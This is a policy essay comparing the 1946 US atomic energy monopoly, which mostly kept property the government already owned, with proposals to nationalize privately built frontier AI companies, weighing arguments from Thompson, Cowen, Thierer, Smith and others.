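# Nationalizing a technology the state built versus one private firms built: nuclear weapons in 1946 and frontier AI today

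## What the United States kept, and what it took, in 1946

In the summer of 1946 the United States made atomic energy a government monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it the only lawful owner of the material that powers an atomic bomb and of every plant able to produce enough of it for a bomb. Private firms could still work for the Commission and apply to use its material.

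The 1946 Act often comes up in arguments about whether a government should take over frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The precedent is attractive because a country with a market economy decided, less than a year after the public learned about atomic bombs, that only the government should own the means of making them. But the government had paid for those means and already owned most of them. Frontier AI companies grew up with private investors and civilian customers, so a government that wanted the same kind of monopoly over their models would start from a different position. How different depends partly on what changed hands in 1946, and the answer is more mixed than the word "monopoly" suggests.

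### The Manhattan Project and its property

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Such a bomb needs material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. The project used uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that engineers had to separate from the common form, and plutonium, which they made in reactors. The legal name for both is "fissionable material". Most of the money went into getting enough of this material, though designing the bomb was also hard.

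President Franklin Roosevelt gave the War Department responsibility for the bomb in October 1941, according to Los Alamos National Lab's *Presidential Executive Order 9816*. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, recommended a special Army organisation. The Army created this organisation, the Manhattan Engineer District, in the summer of 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command in September, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan District Formed*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the District to a large construction company, in that it bought sites, let contracts, hired staff and put up housing.

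Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Atomic Archive puts it at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. By either estimate, the bomb was a large wartime expense but not an exceptional one. Brookings puts wartime spending, also in 1996 dollars, at $24 billion for small arms (without ammunition) and $64 billion for tanks. The project was "financed entirely at public expense", as Newman and Miller wrote in *Patents and Atomic Energy*. James Newman knew the subject from serving as counsel to the Senate committee that handled the legislation.

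Nearly nine-tenths of the spending went to three sites. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) listed the sites' acreages and operators in its first report to Congress. The cost figures come from Brookings.

| Site | Area | Work | Operator in January 1947 | Cost to end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 59,000 acres | Separating uranium-235; research | Tennessee Eastman, Carbide & Carbon Chemicals, Monsanto | $1,188 million |
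| Hanford, Washington | Nearly 400,000 acres | Making plutonium | General Electric | $390 million |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 45,000 acres | Weapons research | University of California | $74 million |

Companies and a university ran these places under contract, on government land and in government buildings. Because of this arrangement, called contractor operation, the District had only a little over 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, at the end of 1946, while its contractors had more than 50,000 people operating its installations. Exceptions included the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, where the government owned only certain buildings and equipment, and the part of the Argonne laboratory that was on the University of Chicago's campus. The New Republic (1947) ranked the Commission, with all that it controlled, as the biggest single industrial enterprise in the country, ahead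 of General Motors and U.S. Steel.

### Four forms of state control

"Nationalization" can mean several different things, and the 1946 Act included more than one. The example of a bridge is enough to distinguish them.

*Retention* means that the state keeps property it already owns and bars others from acquiring the same. For example, the army builds a river's only bridge during a war, and afterward the government keeps it and forbids anyone else to build another. *Expropriation* means that the state takes private property, with or without payment, as when a company builds the bridge with its own money and the government takes it. *Nationalization* is the transfer of a company or a whole industry into state ownership. In the bridge example, the government would acquire the bridge company itself, including its toll income and contracts, either by buying the shares from willing sellers or by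 expropriating them. Under *control without ownership*, often called soft nationalization, the shareholders keep the company and collect the tolls, but officials decide who may cross, with what loads, and how many guards the company must post.

When an American government takes private property for public use, the Constitution requires it to pay the owner *just compensation*. Expropriation in the United States should therefore be a forced sale rather than a confiscation, though the owner and the government may dispute the price for years.

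By these definitions, the 1946 Act was mostly retention, with some expropriation and considerable control without ownership. It was not nationalization in the strict sense, because no atomic company or industry existed to transfer.

### What the government kept

The Commission got most of its property through Section 9, which instructed the President to transfer to it "all interests owned by the United States or any Government agency" in fissionable material, weapons and their parts, plants and equipment, drawings, technical information, patents, contracts, and leases. The government already owned these interests, so no private owner lost anything in the transfer.

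President Harry Truman carried out the transfer at midnight on December 31, 1946. His order, *Executive Order 9816* in the Truman Library's collection, moved the District's civilian employees to the Atomic Energy Commission along with the plants. It did not move the contractors' employees, who had never worked for the government; the Commission took over the contracts instead. The Commission reported that the President had also withdrawn $506 million from the War Department's accounts for the project, given $5 million of it to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and allocated the rest to the Commission, which at once committed about $264 million to obligations it had inherited.

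Although an owner does not normally need a statute to keep its property, the government needed the Atomic Energy Act for two reasons. The Manhattan District had run largely on the President's wartime powers, and the Commission had to adapt the District's arrangements to peacetime. The government also needed a law to prevent private firms from building their own plants, since a chemical company could have done so even if the government kept Oak Ridge.

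Section 4 of the Atomic Energy Act made it unlawful for any person to own a facility for producing fissionable material or to produce the material, and made the Commission the exclusive owner of all such facilities. The only exception was for research facilities too small, in the Commission's opinion, to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Making or transferring production equipment also required a licence, unless it was for research. Contractors could still operate the Commission's facilities, but they could not subcontract without permission, and they had to report on their work, submit to frequent inspection, and follow the Commission's safety and security rules.

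Truman had asked for this in a letter to Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's sponsor, writing that the government must be the exclusive owner and producer of fissionable material (Truman Library, 1946). "The disadvantages of Government monopoly are small", he wrote, compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce substances that affected the safety of the whole nation. He justified the monopoly by the danger of the material rather than by the fact that the public had paid for it. Because the material was both dangerous and publicly funded, nobody in 1946 had to decide which fact justified the monopoly.

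The main political fight was over which officials should hold the monopoly and how much research they should leave free, not over public ownership of the plants. The War Department backed the first bill, known as May–Johnson. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it because they feared military control and heavy secrecy, and they preferred McMahon's bill. But May–Johnson, which lost, would also have put all plants, raw materials, technical information and patents in the sole custody of a commission, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

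### What private people could still do

Sections 6, 7 and 10 governed who could build a weapon, run a reactor or publish a paper, which government ownership of the plants did not settle by itself. These sections applied even to people whose property the government had not taken.

Under section 6 the Commission could make atomic weapons only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The President could direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. It was a crime for anyone else to make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the section covers who makes and holds the weapons and contains nothing about using them, though people sometimes cite it as the legal basis for the President's power to launch them.

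Section 7, on civilian uses, required a licence to use fissionable material or atomic energy, or to make equipment for that purpose, with exemptions for research and medical therapy. Once an industrial or commercial use had become practical, the Commission had to write a report on its social, political, economic and international effects, and could issue licences only after the report had been before a sitting Congress for ninety days. The licences were to be non-exclusive and revocable, and the Commission had to refuse or restrict any that might foster a private monopoly. A note in the United States Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2009) records that Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The new law opened the field to private licensees.

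Section 10 created a new category of secret, *restricted data*. It covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided it could safely release. The definition applied regardless of who produced the data or paid for the research. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, with no government money and no access to government files, would have been holding restricted data. Passing it on was a crime if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that doing so would have either effect. In the worst cases a jury could recommend death. Contractors and licensees also had to agree in writing not to give anyone access until the FBI had investigated that person and the Commission had approved.

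Sections 7 and 10 gave the government control without ownership. A licensee's company and a physicist's notebook stayed private, but the government decided what their owners could do with them.

### What the government took

The 1946 Act also took property that the state did not own. Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material within the jurisdiction of the United States, "now or hereafter produced". The government owed just compensation to anyone who owned such material when the law passed, and to anyone who later produced it lawfully in privately financed research. The Commission could let these people keep the material in their laboratories, but it would still belong to the government.

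Congress also let the Commission extend this clause by adding to the list of fissionable materials any other substance it found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. Someone who legally owned an ordinary material could therefore lose ownership to the Commission once the material was listed, again with compensation.

The government treated uranium and thorium ore more mildly, though the whole enterprise depended on it. Private owners kept their mines but needed a licence to transfer ore once it was out of the ground. The Commission could offer guaranteed prices to bring in supply. It could also requisition or condemn (take by legal process and pay for) ore or ore-bearing land if it judged this necessary. The government reserved the uranium on public lands for itself, subject to existing valid claims.

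The most severe taking was in section 11, on patents. A patent gives its owner a legal right to stop others from using an invention, and in exchange the owner must publish how it works. The government did not want private owners to control bomb technology or publish how it worked. Congress therefore revoked every existing patent on inventions useful *solely* for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and barred new ones. If an invention also had other uses, the owner kept the patent but could not enforce it against anyone using the invention for fissionable material production, atomic weapons or atomic research. Newman and Miller gave the example of a high-vacuum pump, which is used both to separate uranium and in ordinary industry. The patent would still hold against every industrial user, but the Commission could license another manufacturer to make the pump for the Commission's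 own plants.

Owners were entitled to just compensation for all these revocations and for anything the Commission took under section 5. The Commission set the amount, and for inventions it did so through a Patent Compensation Board of its own employees. An owner who thought the figure too low could take half of it at once and sue for the rest. In valuing a patent, the Board had to consider to what extent federal money had paid for the invention.

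By Newman and Miller's account, the argument in Congress became most bitter over patents, the one part of the law that plainly took something from private owners. The House of Representatives replaced the Senate's patent section with one that had no provision for secrecy, although the same House had voted the death penalty for leaking restricted data. The Senate's version won in the end, but the episode suggests that even a small expropriation, in a field most people had first heard of a year earlier, took more political effort than keeping three enormous reservations.

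### How much private property was at stake

Probably very little, although the evidence is better for patents than for anything else.

We have to infer from cost how much fissionable material and which large production plants private owners had in August 1946. Making the material in quantity had taken two sites and nearly $1.6 billion, and the government owned both sites. A private owner is therefore unlikely to have had more than laboratory amounts.

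Captain Robert Lavender, the chief patent adviser to the wartime research office, told the Senate committee that inventors had assigned all the principal inventions to the government. Newman and Miller did not fully accept this, since only the few people who had seen the secret files could check it. As a test, they proposed seeing whether owners came forward to ask for compensation, as they would if much private property had been affected.

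Some owners of revoked patents applied for just compensation, but not many. *Slow Neutrons*, a history of the physicist Enrico Fermi's pre-war patent, cites one such application. About thirty years later, *Incentives & Awards*, a federal study of patent policy, counted 38 cases that the Board had docketed since its creation, including requests for awards and royalties as well as claims for revoked patents. The study singled out four claims related to government purchases of reactors and enriched uranium, which were worth billions of dollars. One of the four was over basic patents on the gaseous diffusion process that Oak Ridge used. The government settled all four for less than $1 million in total, about a twentieth of one percent of what the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945.

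That figure is a minimum. It leaves out the Board's other awards, and settlements reflect bargaining power as well as value. Some owners got nothing because they applied too late. The Dutch firm Philips applied in 1954, and the Board dismissed its claims under a six-year time limit. Philips challenged the dismissal in the D.C. Circuit in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1963). Even if the true loss were fifty times larger, it would still be under three percent of the project's cost.

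Newman and Miller also thought the patent clause mild because a patent on bomb-making equipment would have been worth almost nothing anyway. The inventor could not have built the equipment without the Commission's permission or sold it to anyone but the government. This is true but slightly circular, since the same law had eliminated every other customer. Congress promised compensation for property taken under sections 5 and 11, but not for markets closed by sections 4 and 6. Closing those markets caused little loss because there were hardly any customers in them.

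No company had a reactor business or paying customers in 1946, so there was no civilian industry to complain. In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission described weapons production as the primary application of atomic energy. Its laboratory for developing useful power, in Schenectady, New York, was still under construction, and the distribution of radioactive isotopes to qualified institutions had begun only the previous summer. A little later Time reported that the government would spend nearly $700 million on atomic energy that year, while the major corporations, with research budgets in the hundreds of millions, would spend nothing. Many had refused to take part in the government's project. The report is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the law barred those companies from owning what they might have developed.

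So a member of Congress could vote for a state monopoly of atomic energy in 1946 and take property from almost no one. The government already owned the plants, there were few patents, and the commercial value was years away. The same monopoly over frontier AI would take property from companies that have shareholders, products in daily use and models they trained at their own expense.

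## The argument that frontier AI would have to be taken from its owners

Suppose Congress reenacted the 1946 Act with "frontier AI model" in place of "fissionable material". Section 9, the transfer clause, would transfer to the new agency only what the United States already owned: some software contracts, the government's own computers and the results of some public research. To get the models and the data centres that train and run them, the agency would have to rely on the sections that took private property.

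People often state this objection as the slogan "the government built the bomb, but companies built AI." It is stronger as a set of separate facts, because each made a different part of the 1946 Act easy to pass.

### Five facts about the bomb that are false of AI

1. The government had title to the plants and to nearly all the material in them, so a ban on private ownership left everything where it was. Companies own the weights of their frontier models (the numbers a trained model consists of), and they own or rent the computers. The same ban would force them to sell, surrender or shut down.
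2. The government was the only customer. When Congress closed the market for enriched uranium, no firm lost a sale. Closing the market for frontier AI would cut off people who already pay for it, including businesses that have built another company's model into their own products.
3. Taxpayers were the only funders of the Manhattan Project, and in 1946 they kept what they had paid for. Investors in AI companies put up their money in the hope of profits that mostly lie in the future. A takeover would reach them before the profits did.
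4. The Army and its contractors had hired the staff and vetted them for secret work. The background checks in section 10 therefore continued a wartime habit. Few employees of AI companies have ever needed a security clearance, and many are foreign citizens.
5. The government held the secrets. Section 10 prolonged a secrecy that the project's scientists had already lived under for years. In AI the companies hold the secrets, apart from the large part of the field that researchers have published.

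So the same text would be a different act. In 1946 it was mostly retention. Applied to frontier AI it would be mostly expropriation.

To nationalize frontier AI, the government would have to take it from private firms simply because they own it. If a chemical company had built Oak Ridge with public money but held the deed, Congress would still have had to take the plant from it. The firms' customers and investors affect how many people would lose from a takeover and how strongly they would object. Staff and secrets affect whether the government would get a working laboratory for its money or only buildings and files.

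The argument also applies to only part of the 1946 Act, mainly the sections on ownership. Sections 6, 7 and 10 restricted what private people could make, use and publish, whoever had paid for the work. A licence requirement for frontier models would disrupt far more business than section 7 did, but like section 7, it would leave the property in private hands.

### How companies came to own frontier AI

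Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with private money. Google started its own neural network research group, Google Brain, in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models. Google merged the two groups in 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic began partly as reactions to companies like Google. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the founders of both feared what unrestrained corporate development would do to society, and presented their own laboratories as the ones to trust. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Its leaders soon decided that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed, so in 2019 they added a company that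 could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, also with private investment. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, what had been mainly a research contest became a consumer business too.

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid building an ordinary company, but within four years they needed investors. No government offered to fund the work instead, and none had asked for the product. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The Manhattan Project was part of a race between states only, since no American companies were competing with each other to build the bomb.

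### The money and the customers

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's running count of their capital spending, puts their planned total for 2026 at $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the total could reach $828 billion with a fifth company included.

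To compare this with the Manhattan Project, start from the Brookings estimate of its cost, $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. American consumer prices have risen by a factor of about 2.1 since 1996, which gives

$21.6 billion × 2.1 ≈ $45 billion

in today's money. The middle of the four companies' range is $730 billion, and 730 ÷ 45 is about 16. They are therefore spending the price of roughly sixteen Manhattan Projects in one year, or one about every 23 days.

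Andrew Sharp, who writes for the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a similar comparison in May. Ray Data Co's *2026.19* (2026), a set of notes on the newsletter, records his claim that capital spending in the first quarter came to more than three Manhattan Projects. The claim can be checked against Fitzgerald's figures. The four companies spent over $515 billion in the first three quarters, including about $210 billion in the third. That was a 22 percent rise from the second quarter, which therefore came to about $172 billion, leaving about $133 billion for the first. A third of this is about $44 billion, so the two calculations agree fairly well.

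The ratio is rough and could be higher or lower. Adjusting the 1945 cost for consumer prices alone gives about $35 billion, which would raise the ratio to about 21. Measured against the size of the economy, the ratio is closer to three, because the whole Manhattan Project cost less than 1 percent of one year's national output and $730 billion is a little over 2 percent of this year's. Some of the money also goes to things other than frontier AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Even if only a quarter of the total counted, the four companies would still spend several times the cost of the Manhattan Project each year, and the money comes from shareholders, lenders and customers.

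Frontier AI companies also have many owners and users, whereas the Hanford plutonium plant had no public shareholders or consumer users in 1946. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record. Investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of that day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

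Taking over one AI company would not give the government everything that company needs to operate. Anthropic relies on cloud hosting from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. A government that took Anthropic would get the models, but it would have to rent the computers or take them from the cloud companies too. At Oak Ridge, the Commission got both the process and the plant.

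### Why the companies sell to everyone

Thompson, who founded Stratechery, wrote that article in March 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. The company had refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War had responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Thompson followed the article with another, *Technological Scale and Government Control*. *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, by Sharp and Thompson, describes the second article as being about why government is not the main customer of technology companies. Thompson explained the point at more length that week on the technology talk show TBPN, in *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026).

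Thompson's example is Bob Noyce, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who decided that Intel would sell chips to the government but would not design chips for it. Government work offered guaranteed orders, but the government would take the intellectual property and buy only in limited volume. Volume mattered because most of the cost of a chip comes before the first sale, in design and equipment. A company that spreads this cost over the largest possible market can afford to design the next chip sooner. Noyce therefore aimed at businesses and consumers, and according to Thompson this produced better devices than the government could have ordered or made itself.

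Thompson thinks the same reasoning applies to AI with much greater force. When asked why the government did not just pay a company to make it a model, he told TBPN that government contracts run to single-digit billions of dollars, while the industry's capital spending is approaching a trillion a year. "That is only sustainable and viable if you're selling to everyone," he said. On this year's figures, a $9 billion contract, the top of his range, would cover just over 1 percent of the four largest spenders' capital spending. The government is therefore one small customer among many. It built nuclear technology itself, and everyone involved assumed from the start that they were working in a government programme. AI had to start in private companies because only they could sell to enough people, and they brought the assumption of private property rights with them.

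This gives the argument from origin a reason why the origin was private, which the slogan lacks. It also identifies a practical problem for anyone who wants to copy 1946. If Congress closed the market for frontier AI, it would remove the customers who are supposed to pay for the data centres. The Treasury would have to make up the difference, or the spending would have to fall.

But the problem arises with a closed monopoly, and a state owner could choose an open one. Governments have run telephone networks, railways and airlines with millions of paying customers, and a state-owned AI company could keep selling subscriptions. A government could also spend less. If containing frontier AI mattered more to it than getting the next model quickly, it might run the models it had taken and build fewer data centres.

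Whether "sustainable" is the right word also depends on investors, who may change their minds. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, fear about the cost of the building programme helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology shares, by $1 trillion at the end of October 2026. Schneier and Sanders propose that the United States nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. The companies would still have private origins, but their owners might then be glad to sell, and the objection that the government was taking something from them would be much weaker.

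According to Ray Data Co's *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), which summarises the follow-up article, Thompson expects the government to demand control of any sufficiently powerful technology, including technology built by private companies. He expects it to use coercion if it doesn't have enough influence as a customer.

### Cowen and Thierer against nationalization

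In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that a takeover would lose the United States its lead. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he grants that top-down control produced the atomic bomb, but observes that private firms produced the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a much larger role in the economy. Talent is the scarce input, and leading researchers earn tens of millions of dollars. Governments also have a poor record of scaling up advanced software. He thinks bureaucratic procurement would destroy the companies making the progress and hand the lead to competitors.

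The pay problem is less decisive than it looks, because most Manhattan Project workers were not on the government payroll. Under contractor operation, a private firm could still pay its researchers what it liked, provided that Congress approved the bill, but it could not easily offer them shares in a company whose value might multiply. Cowen's point about the pace of change is stronger. The plants that the Commission inherited could make the same useful material for years, whereas a frontier model loses its lead within months. A model taken by the government would quickly lose value unless the government could also produce its successor.

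All this assumes the aim is to stay ahead. Some people who favour a takeover want development to slow down, and for them the slowdown Cowen predicts is a benefit, at least if rival countries slow down too. Cowen expects those countries would not.

His second objection concerns trust. In *The AI arms race* (2026), on his blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI systems, not from the companies, because a state that can act without constraint may behave worse. His example is the Vietnam War. He wants fast private development, careful military purchasing, and some of the suspicion of government that the anti-war movements of the 1960s and 1970s had.

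Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects both to outright government ownership and to partial stakes, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. Thierer calls such stakes "soft" nationalization, a phrase that others use for control without any ownership. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that a government owner would replace it with officials' choices about which firms and techniques to support. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. In his view, companies under government ownership would work to please officials, who would come to equate the public interest with the interests of the firms they already had.

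His main example of this last effect is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Jimmy Carter appointed to the board in the 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. This is good evidence about capture, but because the board never owned an airline, the example counts against control without ownership at least as much as against nationalization.

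Thierer is more persuasive about what officials do once they have a stake in a company. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. AI models produce text, images and answers to political questions, so a government with similar influence over an AI company could use it to control what people read. There was a fear of secrecy in science in 1946, but plutonium plants such as Hanford did not raise this worry because the public did not rely on them for political information.

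If frontier AI had come out of a national laboratory and the government owned every model today, Thierer would presumably still object. He would say that officials were choosing winners, that contractors were courting them, and that a state monopoly on machines that answer questions was a danger to free speech. He would want the government to privatise the models. Cowen would still worry about an unconstrained government, and might worry more. Their strongest arguments are about what states do with AI, whoever built it. Only Cowen's argument from the record of private firms draws on who built today's models, which he treats as evidence about who is likely to build the next one well.

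### Unlawful, unwise, or unlike 1946

Critics of nationalization often treat three claims as one: that a takeover would be unlawful, that it would be unwise, and that it would be unlike what the United States did in 1946. The fact that private firms built frontier AI proves only the third.

The Constitution permits the government to take private property if it pays just compensation, so private ownership of frontier AI does not make a takeover unlawful. The government would owe the owners compensation, possibly a very large amount. A president who seized a laboratory without authority from Congress might well be acting unlawfully, but the reason would be the lack of authority.

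People draw opposite conclusions from the same history about whether a takeover would be wise. Cowen infers that the government should leave frontier AI to the companies because they built the best models. Schneier and Sanders point to two laboratories whose founders promised to serve humanity and then gave way to the market, and infer that public ownership might serve the original purpose better. Choosing between these views requires knowing how much danger the technology poses, how well a particular government would run it, and what rivals would do in the meantime, which the companies' founding documents don't show.

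The difference in ownership does directly imply that a takeover of frontier AI would be unlike 1946. This is the most modest of the claims, but it matters because it removes a precedent. Someone who says that Americans have nationalized a dangerous technology before, and could do so again, is citing a case in which the government mostly kept its own property. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the dominance of private industry is one of the differences they repeatedly cite. Hatz does not think that such differences make the comparison useless. If a policy worked for nuclear technology but would not work for AI, that is itself a lesson.

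A supporter of nationalization could also cite British coal as a precedent. On January 1, 1947, the same day the Atomic Energy Commission took charge of plants the American government had built, Britain's National Coal Board took over the country's coal mines from private owners, along with about 700,000 workers. Britain was a democracy, and it took full ownership of the mines and compensated the owners.

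Some opponents make the stronger claim that frontier AI is unlike any industry a government has ever nationalized. The size of the workforce doesn't support this claim, since frontier AI companies employ tens of thousands of people and the nationalized British coal industry employed hundreds of thousands. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* reports a forecasting exercise whose participants thought a second Manhattan Project infeasible because AI talent is specialized and dispersed and private leadership is entrenched. Their forecast is weaker evidence than a failed government attempt would be.

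The better reasons to think nationalizing frontier AI would be hard are that the sums are large and that it is unclear where the industry stops. The four big builders of data centres have spent more than $2 trillion on capital projects over their lifetimes, by Fitzgerald's count. A coal mine has a clear boundary, so a company that loses one can work out what it has lost. Anthropic could change hands as a whole, but Google DeepMind is a research group inside a company that uses DeepMind's models in a search engine, a phone system and a cloud service. A government that wanted only the laboratory would have to decide which of Google's computers, engineers and products to take with it.

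## The argument that a technology's power matters more than who built it

Truman justified the 1946 monopoly by the danger of nuclear material, and some people reason the same way about frontier AI. They argue that companies' ownership of their models is no reason to leave a sufficiently powerful technology in private hands, though it may make a takeover expensive and unpopular.

Supporters of this argument appeal to security or public ownership. Ben Thompson and others hold that a state will not tolerate a private organisation whose power rivals its own. People as far apart politically as Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump want the public to have a share of AI companies' profits, and some of them also want it to have a say in how the companies use AI.

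### A bomb invented by a private company

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced AI chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson, writing in Stratechery that March during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, took the comparison literally. He wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company".

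Thompson explained why by comparing Iran and North Korea. The United States could bomb Iran, as it was doing that week, but not North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. A few capabilities are strong enough to change what even the most powerful government is free to do. If AI becomes one of them, a company that decides how the military may use its models is building a power base that could rival the military's. Thompson thought the models of March 2026 were obviously not that powerful, but he pointed out that nobody had argued more loudly than Amodei that AI was becoming that powerful.

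If they are, Thompson saw only two possible outcomes. Anthropic could accept a subordinate position and leave final decisions about its models to Congress and the President. Otherwise, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Neither outcome is nationalization. If Anthropic gave way, the government would control the company, but its shareholders would still own it. If the government destroyed the company, there would be little left to own. So the hypothetical supports the government's supremacy over the company, but state ownership is only one possible way to achieve that.

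If a chemical company had built an atomic bomb with its own money in 1944, it is very hard to imagine Congress letting the company keep it. The 1946 Act gives this view some support, because it covered fissionable material and atomic secrets no matter who produced them. The company would probably have lost its plants too, though Congress might have written a milder law if it had had to buy them.

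### Thompson's prediction and his preferences

Thompson's main claim is a prediction about what governments do. He contrasts it with an argument about what ought to happen from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Luckey's argument would apply to a weak government as much as to a strong one. Thompson agrees with Luckey, but his own argument, which he calls "much more basic and brutal", is that the government has the weapons and will not tolerate an independent power.

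He states his preferences separately, and a reader could accept his prediction without sharing them. He does not want the government to destroy Anthropic, but if only a few people are to control powerful AI, he would rather they were in the US government than at Anthropic. He also wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with AI surveillance.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Thompson slides from describing how powerful actors behave to telling people to accept it. The criticism is partly fair, since Thompson does write that might makes right, and he tells Anthropic to align itself with that reality. But advising someone to give way to a stronger party can be sensible even when that party is in the wrong, and most of the article makes sense as such advice.

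Wiblin's other objection is more damaging because it concerns the prediction itself. If officials had concluded that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, he would expect them to deal with the whole industry, propose legislation, make rules against leaks to China and try to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company over the terms of a contract. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the American government already acts on Thompson's logic. The government moved a little closer to the prediction in June, when Trump signed an order asking all AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that the review was voluntary.

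In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith adds a justification to the prediction. He argues that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force, because it couldn't make laws or protect anyone if a private militia could defeat it. That is why Americans may own guns but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, a company with full control of it would be like a private citizen with a nuclear bomb. Smith is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes how the administration behaved, but he thinks this argument has to win.

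The premise is hard to dispute, but it supports public ownership less directly than it seems to. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets for the American military, and its shares trade on the stock exchange. The state keeps its monopoly on force because Lockheed hands over the jets and has no say in whom they bomb. An AI company is a harder case because it keeps running the model on computers it owns or rents, and could use the model for its own purposes. A government worried about this would want to know what the company's strongest models were doing inside the company. Inspectors could find this out without the government buying the company, provided they were competent and the company could not hide things from them.

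Smith also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who disagrees and thinks the government should simply have cancelled Anthropic's contract. Ball argues that by threatening the whole business, the government tells every company in America that private property lasts only until the government wants it for national security. His objection applies to Thompson's logic generally, because if a technology's power alone decides whether the government can take control of it, owners lose protection as their product improves.

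### Predictions of a government takeover

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, written before the dispute began, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would start a formal government project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He thought it insane to let a startup develop superintelligence, which would go far beyond that level. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote.

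The forecast has not yet come true, though it still has up to two years to run. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades it as open because national-security agencies are more involved with AI than they were, but there is no government project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) checked the related predictions in May. The laboratories had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President require companies to put government orders first. Most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had done much better. If governments reliably took control as a technology grew more powerful, as the security argument holds, the political predictions should have begun to come true along with the technical ones. Officials may instead react late and all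 at once, roughly as they did with the atomic bomb, but that possibility makes the argument difficult to test in advance.

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, warned in March that nationalization would follow if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the armed forces. In June he told TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", and that he had been warning other technology executives for six months, according to Lichtenberg. Unlike Thompson, Karp expects voters to demand a takeover because they are angry about layoffs, and he advises companies to stop crediting AI for job cuts they made for other reasons. Palantir sells software to the military, so he has an obvious interest in persuading other companies to work with it.

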